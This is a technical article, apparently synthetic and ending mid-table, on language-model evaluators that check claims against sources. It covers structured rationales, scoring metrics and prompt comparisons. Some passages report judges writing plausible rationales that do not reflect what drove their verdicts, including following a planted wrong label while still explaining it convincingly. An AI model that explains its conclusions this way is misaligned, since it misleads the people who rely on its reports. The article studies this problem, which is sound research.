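# Structured rationales in fact-checking by language-model evaluators

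## What a fact-checking evaluator does and what a structured rationale contains

A fact-checking evaluator is a language model that reads two texts and judges whether the first supports the second. The first text, the *source*, might be a news article, a contract or a page of search results. The second, the *claim*, can be a single statement, a sentence from a summary or a chatbot's whole answer. A claim counts as supported if the source states or implies it. The evaluator's final label, usually something like "supported" or "not supported", is its *verdict*. Researchers also call such a model a judge, and they rely on it because language models produce far more summaries and answers than people could check by hand.

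Some evaluators return only the verdict. Others add a *structured rationale*, a set of fields named in the prompt: a quotation from the source, the location of the error in the claim, an explanation of what is wrong, and a proposed correction. The fuller answer takes longer to generate and tends to look more trustworthy. Only evidence can settle whether it is also more accurate and whether a person can check it more easily.

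### What counts as unsupported

A source may contradict a claim or simply not mention it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these cases by labelling each of its 185,445 claims as supported, refuted, or "not enough info". Annotators wrote the claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Because a person can hold two citizenships, Thorne and colleagues advised annotators not to treat the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, though many readers would. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough to refute it.

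Papers on summarisation make a similar distinction in different terms. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines *intrinsic* errors as those that distort information in the source and *extrinsic* errors as those that add information a reader could not infer from it. *HalluLens* (2025) redefines an extrinsic error as one inconsistent with the model's training data, so two papers that report extrinsic error rates may be counting different things.

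Sources can also conflict. AVeriTeC, another fact-checking dataset, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence, and *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tests whether evaluators use it. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, one passage of evidence refuted the claim for healthy people, and another added a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges had both passages and the "conflicting" label available, but returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96. A reader who saw only that verdict would not learn about the qualification. On the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the panel picked a side 18.7% of the time, and four individual judges did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. Xu warns that nobody has independently validated those labels, so the exact rates call for some caution.

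Checking a claim against a source is different from checking whether it is true. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2025) treats the two as separate branches of research and covers only the first. The difference matters most when a claim is true but missing from the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman et al., 2025) gives the example of an article about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid. A summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, but the name appears nowhere in the article. An evaluator that checks against the source has to reject the summary, just as it would reject one that named the wrong asteroid, Bennu.

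In the systems that the 2020 summarisation paper examined, more than 90% of the added information was false, so the two kinds of check would rarely have disagreed. Models that know more will presumably add more true information, which would make disagreements more common. Skill at one also doesn't imply skill at the other, at least when models write answers instead of judging them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% at staying within a given document and 57.1% at answering factual questions from memory, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%.

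### The four fields on one example

Peisakhovsky and colleagues open their paper with a short article about Apollo 11. According to the article, Neil Armstrong was 38 and Buzz Aldrin 39, the mission launched on July 16, 1969, and the landing came four days later. The machine-written summary gives both men the age of 39 and has them landing on July 16. Filled in for these two errors, a structured rationale might look like this:

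| Field | The ages | The date |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from the source | "Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39" | "launched from the Kennedy Space Center on July 16, 1969"; "landed on the Moon four days later" |
| Location in the summary | "both 39 years old" | "July 16, 1969", where it dates the landing |
| Explanation | Only Aldrin was 39. Armstrong was 38. | July 16 is the date of the launch, not of the landing. |
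| Correction | "aged 38 and 39" | Date the landing to July 20 |

A bare label of "not supported" would have been correct. But an evaluator that noticed the error in the ages and missed the one in the date would have given the same label. So would even an evaluator that missed both errors and objected that the summary doesn't mention that Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, which is an omission rather than an error. All of these evaluators would get full marks for the verdict, and readers could distinguish them only by their rationales.

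The fields are harder to fill than they look in the table. No sentence in the article contains the date July 20, so the quotation for the second error needs two passages, and the reader has to add four days to July 16. The location of an error can also be hard to specify. An evaluator could mark the error about ages at "both", "39", or the whole phrase. The date error has no wrong word to mark, since July 16 and the landing are both in the article and only their combination is false. Peisakhovsky and colleagues gave up marking spans of text for this reason and describe each error in a sentence instead.

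When the source does not mention a claim, there is nothing to quote. Jacovi and colleagues tried judge prompts that handle this differently. Their toy source contains two facts, that apples are red and that bananas are yellow. For the claim that bananas are green, the evaluator should quote the line that bananas are yellow. For the claim that bananas are cheaper than apples, one prompt tells the evaluator to leave the quotation empty, while another asks for a passage that comes close without fully supporting the claim. Leaving the quotation empty is more honest but gives a human checker nowhere to start looking.

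An evaluation can require a rationale without grading it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) prompts judges for a verdict, a score, a confidence level and a rationale, but calculates accuracy from the verdict alone, so a nonsensical rationale would not lower a judge's accuracy figure.

### Where the format came from

The quotation field has a clear precedent in FEVER, where a system that answered "supported" or "refuted" got credit only if it also returned the right evidence sentences from Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues' best baseline labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right, so it gave the right label without the right evidence on about 19% of claims.

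People wrote explanations and corrections before models did. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes DeFacto, a dataset published in 2023 for which annotators reviewed 2,561 machine-written summaries of news articles. They found errors in 71.1% of the summaries. For each of these, the annotator explained the problem, picked a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for fixing the summary and followed it. One summary placed a disputed scene of iguanas and snakes in the programme *Planet Earth II*. The programme's name never appears in the article text, so the annotator wrote an instruction to remove it from the summary, and did so.

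That fix is typical. Annotators mostly removed content that the article did not mention, and mostly replaced content that the summariser had misread. An evaluator that merges the two kinds of error into one label loses a useful hint about how to fix the summary. DeFacto also shows that the task constrains some fields only loosely. When Liu and colleagues collected extra annotations for 100 summaries, annotators chose matching evidence sentences only 44% of the time, so an evaluator whose quotation differs from the annotator's may have found an equally good one.

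A third line of work, separate from checking sources, had models write out intermediate steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting worked examples into the prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) highlights a result in which accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 16% to 47%, and describes the technique as standard since then. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, do much the same without worked examples.

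A chain of thought comes before the answer, whereas an explanation usually follows it, as Wei and colleagues point out. When they had models write the reasoning after the answer instead, performance was about the same as with no reasoning. The test used mathematics problems and models from 2022, so it does not settle how a fact-checking prompt should order its fields. But it raises a doubt about prompts that ask for the verdict before the rationale, because a model generates text from left to right and a rationale written after the verdict cannot help to produce it.

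### Scoring the verdicts

Most studies score evaluators by comparing their verdicts with human labels, and the choice of metric can reverse their ranking. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are correct and 10 contain an error. Evaluator A accepts all 100. Evaluator B flags 20, 8 of which contain an error. A has the higher accuracy, 90% against 86%, but B finds 8 of the 10 errors and A finds none.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
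|---|---|---|
| Erroneous summaries flagged (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Correct summaries flagged (of 90) | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Precision on errors | undefined | 40% |
| Recall on errors | 0% | 80% |
| F1 on errors | 0% | 53% |
| F1 on correct summaries | 95% | 92% |
| Macro-F1 | 47% | 73% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged summaries that contain an error, here 8 of 20. *Recall* is the share of erroneous summaries that the evaluator flags, here 8 of 10. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low unless both are reasonably high. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for erroneous and correct summaries, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of erroneous summaries flagged (80% for B) and the share of correct ones accepted (87%).

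Evaluator A has the higher plain accuracy, even though it has found no errors. The same problem occurs with real judges. Jacovi and colleagues tested judges on 402 responses, the large majority of them supported by their documents. With one prompt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 83.7% accurate while accepting 98% of the unsupported responses. Its macro-F1 was 47, the same as evaluator A's. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with newer judges on 320 responses. The most accurate judge was an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 80.9%, but its F1 on the unsupported responses was only 24.7. GPT-5 with a revised prompt was less accurate, at 71.6%, but had an F1 of 50.3 on the unsupported responses. Cheng and colleagues selected two judges by macro-F1, and GPT-5 was one of them.

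Erroneous summaries can also outnumber correct ones. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) used a test set with 125 erroneous summaries and 25 correct ones. An evaluator that rejected every summary in that set would have an accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The paper reports balanced accuracy.

Precision and recall can also count errors instead of texts. Peisakhovsky and colleagues do this in FINAL, their benchmark for finding each error in a summary. The best of four models from 2024 reached an F1 of 0.67 on it. In the Apollo example, an evaluator that reports only the error in the ages has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. If it reports both errors and also reports the omission of the first man on the Moon as an error, its recall is 1 and its precision is two thirds. An F1 over errors is not comparable with an F1 over texts, even for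 the same summaries.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

A rationale is *correct* if it describes a real discrepancy between the claim and the source. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful* if it reports what actually drove the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that the confusion was dangerous. (Many papers on summarisation also call a summary faithful when its source supports it. That is a property of the summary and has no bearing on anybody's rationale.)

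An example from Laban and colleagues shows that a correct verdict can come with a false but plausible explanation. A news article reports that Mary Berry, a judge on a baking show, announced she would not stay with it on Channel 4. The summary repeats this but wrongly calls Berry "he". GPT-4 rejected the summary and pointed to the pronoun. Alpaca-13B, a much smaller model, also rejected it, but said that the article does not mention Berry's announcement. The article does mention it, but a reader without the article would have little reason to doubt the explanation, because it is specific and concerns the right person.

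Nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful. If the model missed the announcement, its false explanation is an accurate report of why it rejected the summary. GPT-4's explanation, though true, might have played no part in its verdict. This is a real possibility, since *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges' verdicts shifted with irrelevant labels that their justifications never mentioned.

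These properties need different tests. Anyone with both texts can check whether an explanation is correct, and a survey of readers can establish whether it is plausible. Neither method works for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

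A rationale is faithful if it reflects what drove the evaluator's verdict, and how much that matters depends on what the rationale is for. A person who wants to know whether one summary is accurate can check a correct explanation against the passage it quotes, without knowing how the evaluator reached its verdict. But a person deciding whether to trust the evaluator on the next thousand summaries without reading them does need to know what drives its verdicts. Researchers can test this only indirectly, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

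## Prompt comparisons of bare labels and rationales

The most direct test of whether a rationale improves the verdict keeps the evaluator and test items fixed and changes only what the prompt requests. Researchers have run such comparisons since 2023, but few of the comparisons changed one thing at a time. A prompt that requests a rationale often also splits the text into sentences or tells the evaluator to be strict, and either change can affect the score by itself.

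### Five kinds of prompt on 150 summaries

Laban and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2023 on the 125 erroneous and 25 correct summaries mentioned above, which come from FactCC, a dataset of news articles paired with single summary sentences. A program created the errors by swapping a date, name, number or pronoun, or by negating the sentence.

The prompts fall into five groups. Plain prompts briefly describe the task and present the two texts. A second group adds one to three worked examples, and a third casts the model as a journalist checking a text before publication. Chain-of-thought prompts instruct the model to give reasoning steps and then an answer, while generate-with-evidence prompts instruct it to answer first and then give the evidence. Twelve models received all five kinds of prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy for six of them, averaged over the prompts in each group.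 It covers only the answers because the explanations were graded separately.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-003) | 82.3 | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 82.3 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Bard | 79.3 | 82.0 | 71.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| Mean of all twelve | 70.4 | 71.1 | 67.3 |

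GPT-4, the strongest language model tested, scored highest with the plain prompts. Its score fell by 5.6 points when it had to reason first and by 13.3 points when it had to add evidence afterwards. On average across the twelve models, reasoning first made almost no difference, although eight improved and four got worse. Adding evidence lowered the average score by about three points.

Laban and colleagues' text and table don't match on the effect of order. They write that giving the answer before the evidence beat chain of thought in 8 of the 12 models, but in their table chain of thought is ahead in 10, all except GPT-3.5-turbo and the much weaker Babbage-001. They also write that the journalist persona improved GPT-3.5-turbo, but its score in the table drops from 84.3 to 75.1. The text may describe an earlier run. The table is the better guide because it holds the actual scores, so the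 8-of-12 figure is weak support for putting the answer first.

The test is also small, with only 25 correct summaries. Each one that a model wrongly rejects lowers its balanced accuracy by two points, so GPT-4's loss from reasoning first could come from about three summaries per prompt. The task was easy for SummaC and QAFactEval, two specialised checkers that return a score with no rationale, which reached 96.8 and 93.6. Laban and colleagues suspect that these programs rely on patterns particular to simple swapped-word errors and would do worse on harder ones.

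### What the order of the fields can change

Because a model generates text from left to right, the verdict can depend on the rationale only if the rationale comes first. Let *x* be the prompt, including the source and the claim, *v* the verdict and *r* the rationale. An evaluator that answers first draws *v* from P(*v* | *x*) and then *r* from P(*r* | *x*, *v*). An evaluator that explains first draws *r* from P(*r* | *x*) and then *v* from P(*v* | *x*, *r*).

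A request for a rationale may affect the label even when the label comes first, because the request is part of *x*. A model that knows it will have to quote a passage may judge more strictly before it has quoted anything. GPT-4 lost 13 points with the evidence prompts, but the evidence followed the answer and can't have caused the loss. The cause must have been the wording of the prompts or the script that extracted answers from longer output. When one reply covers several claims, the rationale for the first claim precedes the label for the second and can affect it. A reasoning model may also base its label on its chain of thought even if the label is the first field, though the rationale field does not necessarily give the same reasoning.

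*Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested what a model writes when the prompt already contains a wrong label. The test used 350 numerical claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and in one condition every prompt included the sentence "This claim is considered False." With most of eight prompt styles, GPT-4o-mini repeated this label on 47% to 73% of the claims for which it was wrong. Some of those errors would have occurred anyway, since the model was at best 69% accurate without the hint. Another language model graded how well the explanations agreed with the evidence. For most styles, the planted label changed these grades by no more than 0.1 on a five-point scale, and even the styles that followed the label most often kept grades of about 4.3 to 4.5. The grader may have been too lenient, but the result suggests that a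 model can write a plausible rationale for a label it did not reach by reasoning.

No prompt style was consistently best when Serafeimidi left the label out. GPT-4o-mini did best on numerical claims with a prompt that first relates the evidence to the claim (69.4%), and did best with worked examples on claims that combine several Wikipedia pages (65.3%). A prompt that breaks the claim into parts gave both tested models their lowest accuracy on numerical claims, but it was among the most resistant to planted labels. Serafeimidi requested an explanation in all eight styles, so the thesis has no label-only prompt to compare them with.

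### Seven templates on three judges

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on three models from 2024 before choosing the judges for FACTS Grounding. Their appendix prints all the templates except one named after SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Two of the seven use JSON, a text format with named fields.

| Template | What it requests | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level | One label for the whole response, with a closing instruction to think step by step | Reasoning, then label |
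| Implicit span-level | Each sentence copied out and labelled, then a final label | Labels only |
| Span-level | A separate call for each span of the response, with a label and a pointer to the evidence | Label, then pointer |
| JSON | For each sentence, one of four labels, a short rationale and an excerpt, plus a warning to be very strict | Label, rationale, excerpt |
| JSON (alt) | The same fields, without the warning and with a different rule for excerpts | Label, rationale, excerpt |
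| JSON with double-check | The JSON template, then a yes-or-no call for each sentence that includes only the sentence and its excerpt | As JSON, then a bare answer |

None of these templates requests only a label. The response-level template invites reasoning before the label, although it looks like a bare-label request, while both JSON templates put the label before the rationale. If only order mattered, the response-level template should have had the advantage.

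It did not, at least for two of the judges. In the next table, each cell gives the number of unsupported responses that the judge accepted, out of 62, then the number of supported responses that it rejected, out of 344, and then the macro-F1 in brackets. The counts follow from the published error rates, which are all multiples of 1/62 or 1/344. (They add up to 406 responses, although Jacovi and colleagues give the total as 402.)

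| Template | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 58, 4 (51.5) | 59, 14 (48.8) | 45, 23 (61.9) |
| Implicit span-level | 54, 11 (55.4) | 54, 5 (56.7) | 28, 39 (70.2) |
| Span-level | 40, 35 (63.1) | 49, 35 (55.8) | 13, 77 (68.9) |
| JSON | 20, 59 (69.7) | 35, 18 (71.5) | 21, 122 (56.0) |
| JSON (alt) | 33, 40 (66.8) | 43, 14 (66.0) | 29, 106 (55.4) |
| JSON with double-check | 11, 135 (57.6) | 23, 73 (64.9) | 16, 168 (49.5) |

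All three judges caught many more errors with the JSON template than with the response-level one, but they also rejected more supported responses, and the number of these added false alarms varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 24 more errors with only 4 more false alarms. GPT-4o caught 38 more, with 55 more false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also caught 24 more, but it raised 99 more false alarms, and its macro-F1 fell by almost six points.

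Whether JSON made Claude a worse judge depends on the metric. With JSON, Claude caught 24 more of the 62 unsupported responses but wrongly flagged 99 more of the 344 supported ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% because 24 of 62 is the larger share. Its macro-F1 fell because the F1 on supported responses dropped from 90.4 to 75.6, while the F1 on unsupported ones rose only from 33.3 to 36.4. Someone screening medical summaries might accept more false flags in order to catch more unsupported responses, but someone who has to reread every flagged text probably would not.

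The double-check moved all three judges further in the same direction. They caught 5 to 12 more errors than with plain JSON but raised 46 to 76 more false alarms, so macro-F1 fell for each. False alarms probably rose because the second call leaves out the rest of the document and the response. A sentence that begins with "they" may look unsupported next to a single excerpt even when the source fully supports it.

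It is hard to say which part of the JSON template helped GPT-4o and Gemini. The implicit span-level template, which has sentence labels but no rationales or excerpts, raised GPT-4o's score by about 4 points and Gemini's by about 8 over the response-level template. Claude did best with this template, so it gained from labelling sentence by sentence and lost from whatever else JSON added. The strictness warning can't explain most of the gain for GPT-4o and Gemini, because they did nearly as well with JSON (alt), which lacks it. The remaining candidates are the four-way label, the rationale and the excerpt, which always appear together. Separating their effects takes experiments that remove one component at a time, such as CLATTER. Asking for a list of every error, which can work better than asking a yes-or-no question, changes the task in another way.

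With only 62 unsupported responses, a miss rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's drop from 58 missed errors to 20 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between Gemini's two JSON templates, 35 against 43, could well be. Jacovi and colleagues also picked each judge's best template using the same responses they scored it on, which slightly inflates the scores of the chosen templates.

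### A slight revision and five newer comparisons

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested newer judges for the same benchmark. They also compared the earlier prompt with a version they call slightly modified, running five judges with both. By their published rates, 68 of the 320 responses were unsupported and 252 were supported.

| Judge | Macro-F1, old to revised | Errors caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 252) |
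|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 to 65.2 | 19 to 46 | 18 to 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4 to 65.3 | 26 to 33 | 32 to 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 to 64.1 | 23 to 31 | 19 to 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.9 to 55.7 | 10 to 12 | 3 to 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4 to 51.3 | 23 to 7 | 24 to 13 |

(Cheng and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt twice, at 63.4 and at 54.8. The table uses the higher score.)

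The revision made four of the judges stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. GPT-5 found more than twice as many errors as before, and its false alarms almost quadrupled. Cheng and colleagues did not publish the revised wording, so readers can't tell whether it changed the rationale. The slight revision lowered one judge's macro-F1 by 12 points and raised another's by 3. The table is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a difference of a few points between a prompt with a rationale and one without may have little to do with the rationale.

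Newer models' scores are also modest. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, missed 22 of the 68 errors even with the prompt that suited it better. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a macro-F1 of 71.5 on the first test set but no more than 56.9 on this one. Cheng and colleagues don't specify which of the earlier templates they reused, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Still, a drop of that size shows that a score on one small test set doesn't guarantee a similar score on another.

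### Reasoning about one claim at a time

*HalluMeasure* (Akbar, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the reasoning step. The system first splits a response into the smallest statements that can be checked. Three sentences about new gadgets, for example, become ten claims, including one that a product called Hush earplugs exists. Claude 3 Sonnet then labels each claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted, absent from the source, or impossible to evaluate. If it finds an error, it also picks one of ten error types, such as a wrong number or an overgeneralisation.

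Akbar and colleagues tested two versions of a prompt. In one, the model writes one to three sentences of reasoning before the label and again before the error type. In the other, it writes only the label and the error type. They ran each version with either a separate call for each claim or a single call for all of them. Reasoning first with a separate call for each claim worked best of the four combinations. It beat three existing checkers by 10 points of F1 on summaries of technology news, but that margin compares whole systems, so it doesn't measure how much the reasoning added.

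The labels in this task are finer than in FactCC, which may be why reasoning looks more useful here. If an article reports that revenue rose "according to the company", and the summary states only that revenue rose, the right label is "partially supported". A model could easily miss the missing attribution on a quick reading, whereas a swapped date is obvious. However, the method takes considerable compute, because the ten gadget claims need ten calls, each with the whole source in the prompt.

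### Twelve judges with and without a rationale

The cleanest experimental comparison comes from a study of a related task. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a judge picks the better response or calls a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. A human annotator's preference counts as the correct answer. Only truthfulness resembles fact-checking, and most items have no source document to check against.

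The prompts are nearly ideal for this question. One version allows only the verdicts, while the other calls for one or two sentences of reasoning per criterion before the same verdicts, so the rationale can influence them. Judges assessed the five criteria either in one call or in five separate calls. The table gives the change in macro-F1 from adding the rationale.

| | All twelve judges | Seven reliable judges |
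|---|---|---|
| Five criteria in one call | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| One criterion per call | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The average gain in joint calls disappears among the reliable judges, which returned a readable verdict at least 90% of the time in every condition and include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the gain came from the three judges with the most unreadable verdicts, which improved by 7.0 points on average, while six of the other nine got worse. The share of readable verdicts from those three judges also rose by 10.9 percentage points, so the rationale seems to have helped them partly by getting them to complete the form properly. A better output format could also provide that benefit.

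Rationales in separate calls hurt judgments of truthfulness most, with a loss of 4.6 points. Annotators called 72% of the truthfulness comparisons a tie, and judges in general call far fewer ties than people do. Requiring a rationale may lead a judge to report a difference where people saw none, though Mikhailov and colleagues did not test this explanation. This effect would matter less in fact-checking, where the evaluator doesn't compare two responses, but a rationale might similarly lead the evaluator to report an error that isn't there.

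Prompt wording also affected the scores. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt without rationales. Averaged over all judges and languages, the choice of version changed the score on any one criterion by at most 2.5 points. For a single judge in a single language, the best and worst versions were 5.5 to 9.6 points apart on average. A test of one judge with one pair of prompts could therefore show an apparent benefit or harm from rationales that disappears with different wording.

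The rationales did not help readers spot wrong verdicts either. In a follow-up test, annotators read only the rationale and guessed which verdict it supported. They correctly identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales for wrong verdicts and 85% of those for correct ones, so a rationale that fits its verdict does not indicate that the verdict is right.

### How reasoning narrows the scores

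A model assigns a probability to each possible label, and software can read these probabilities as well as the label that the model prints. An operator who worries about missed errors could then flag every claim whose probability of being supported is below, say, 0.9. This would give the operator more control over the balance between missed errors and false alarms than rewording the prompt would.

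Writing a rationale before the score makes such probabilities less informative, because it commits the model to one line of argument and concentrates the probability around one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation before the score. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, a set of human preferences, the standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it, after scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

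The notation from above helps to explain this. A judge's overall probability for a verdict is a sum over all the rationales it might write:

P(*v* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) P(*v* | *x*, *r*), summed over *r*

In practice the judge writes only one rationale, and software reads P(*v* | *x*, *r*) for that one. If half of the possible rationales lead to "supported" and half to "not supported", the verdict is uncertain overall, but any single run can look nearly certain. Averaging over several runs would recover some of the lost information, but would take several times as much computation.

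The effect of an explanation on accuracy depends on how the software uses the scores. When Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o's most probable score, its agreement with human preferences was slightly higher with an explanation (85.1%) than without one (84.0%). When they averaged its score distribution instead, agreement was slightly lower with an explanation (87.4%) than without one (88.0%). With averaging, the gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which reached 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one. Prompts without an explanation did better in 30 of the 40 scoring comparisons that used averages.

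The pattern reversed when small models had to rank two responses directly. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark when it had to pick a winner without explaining first. These are all preference tasks, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to fact-checking. The narrowing depends more on how models generate text than on the task, so it probably occurs in fact-checking too.

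### Models that reason anyway

Bare-label and rationale prompts differ less for current models than they did for GPT-4 in 2023, because many current models reason whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so PRIMEAPE's ban on extra text probably did not stop them from working through the problem before answering. This may be one reason adding a rationale helped the reliable judges so little.

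The better comparison for such models is reasoning switched on versus off. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on texts and agent records (logs of a model's plans, its calls to software tools and the results) into which language models had inserted errors. They report that explicit thinking improves error detection only partially and that a model's underlying ability still limits how well it detects errors.

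The text items come without a source, so they test the model's own knowledge. Judging the agent records is closer to checking against a source, because the error conflicts with something else in the same record, such as a search result that the agent misread. The agent records were also harder. The best score was about 84% on the texts, 72.4% on the English agent records and 64.6% on the Chinese ones, with half credit for answering "uncertain".

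Qiu and colleagues also scored the additional fields on the texts, which required a model that reported an error to identify the passage containing it and supply the correct fact. Nearly every model did substantially worse at this than at detecting an error.

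## Which parts of the structure raise accuracy

The JSON template that helped two of the three FACTS Grounding judges combined several instructions, so it was unclear which of them mattered. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan et al., 2025) built up a similar procedure one instruction at a time and measured accuracy after each addition.

The procedure starts with *claim splitting*, which means breaking a claim into smaller statements, or sub-claims, and checking each one separately. The method spread after FActScore, a 2023 system that broke machine-written biographies into single facts and reported the share that a knowledge source supported. If a sentence contains three facts and one is wrong, a label on each fact shows where the error is. It is much less certain whether splitting also makes the overall verdict more accurate.

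### One claim, step by step

CLATTER puts the whole procedure into one prompt, and the model works through it in a single reply before giving its verdict:

1. Split the claim into the smallest statements that can still be checked against the source.
2. For each sub-claim, look for a passage in the source that supports or refutes it.
3. Label the sub-claim entailed if a passage supports it, contradicted if a passage refutes it, and neutral if there is no such passage.
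4. Accept the claim only if every sub-claim is entailed.

Eliav and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that charity can be wrong for two reasons: bad intentions, and the dependency it perpetuates. The model turns each reason into a sub-claim. It labels the sub-claim about dependency entailed because it finds a passage that supports it, and the one about intentions neutral because it finds nothing for or against it. A single neutral label is enough to reject the whole claim.

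A contradicted sub-claim leads to the same verdict as a neutral one, so distinguishing them can't improve accuracy through the final rule. If the distinction helps, it must be by changing how the model reads the source. Eliav and colleagues suspect that having to choose between the two labels makes the model read more closely.

Splitting a claim can also lose information. Suppose the source mentions two women named Ann Jansson, one a former footballer and the other a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A claim that the footballer won the medal splits into two sub-claims, and the source seems to support both. CLATTER's prompt therefore also includes an instruction to check combinations of sub-claims. In the replies that Eliav and colleagues reviewed manually, the models performed this check but never caught a contradiction with it.

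### Eight models on three datasets

The main test used 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them supported. ClaimVerify contains sentences from AI search engines with the pages they cite, LFQA contains long answers based on retrieved documents, and TofuEval contains summaries of interview transcripts. The baseline prompt asked whether the claim was consistent with the document and left the method to the model. Standard models (those without special training to reason) were told to think step by step with both prompts, so the test compares guided reasoning with unguided reasoning.

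The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four models of each type.

| | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +4.9 | +3.2 | −2.3 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning models | +5.2 | +1.4 | +4.7 | +3.8 |

Eliav and colleagues report that reasoning models gained 3.76 points, about twice as much as standard models, and conclude that reasoning models follow such instructions better. But the whole difference comes from TofuEval, where all four standard models lost accuracy. Standard models gained slightly more on average over the other two datasets, although reasoning models had a slightly larger gain on one of them, ClaimVerify.

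The TofuEval gain for reasoning models also depends heavily on two of them, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The other two, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 had baselines of 70.22% and 71.23%, while the other six models had baselines between 77.8% and 80.2%. Neither 70.22% nor 71.23% is a possible score on 500 items, so a few replies were probably missing.

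Some of the benefit may come from following any orderly procedure. Eliav and colleagues also tried a prompt that has the model write questions about the claim, answer them once from the claim and once from the source, and compare the answers. Reasoning models averaged 78.3% accuracy with this prompt, compared with 76.3% with the baseline and 80.1% with CLATTER. But the same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TofuEval from 79.0% to 65.8%.

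### Adding one step at a time

Eliav and colleagues tested the contribution of each component in an ablation, using 100 claims per dataset and the same eight models. Each row of the table adds one instruction to those in the row above. The last three columns show averages of the published scores.

| Prompt | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | All | Standard models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
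| Baseline | 71.0 | 82.6 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| + splitting | 71.1 | 80.5 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| + three-way labels | 73.1 | 79.5 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
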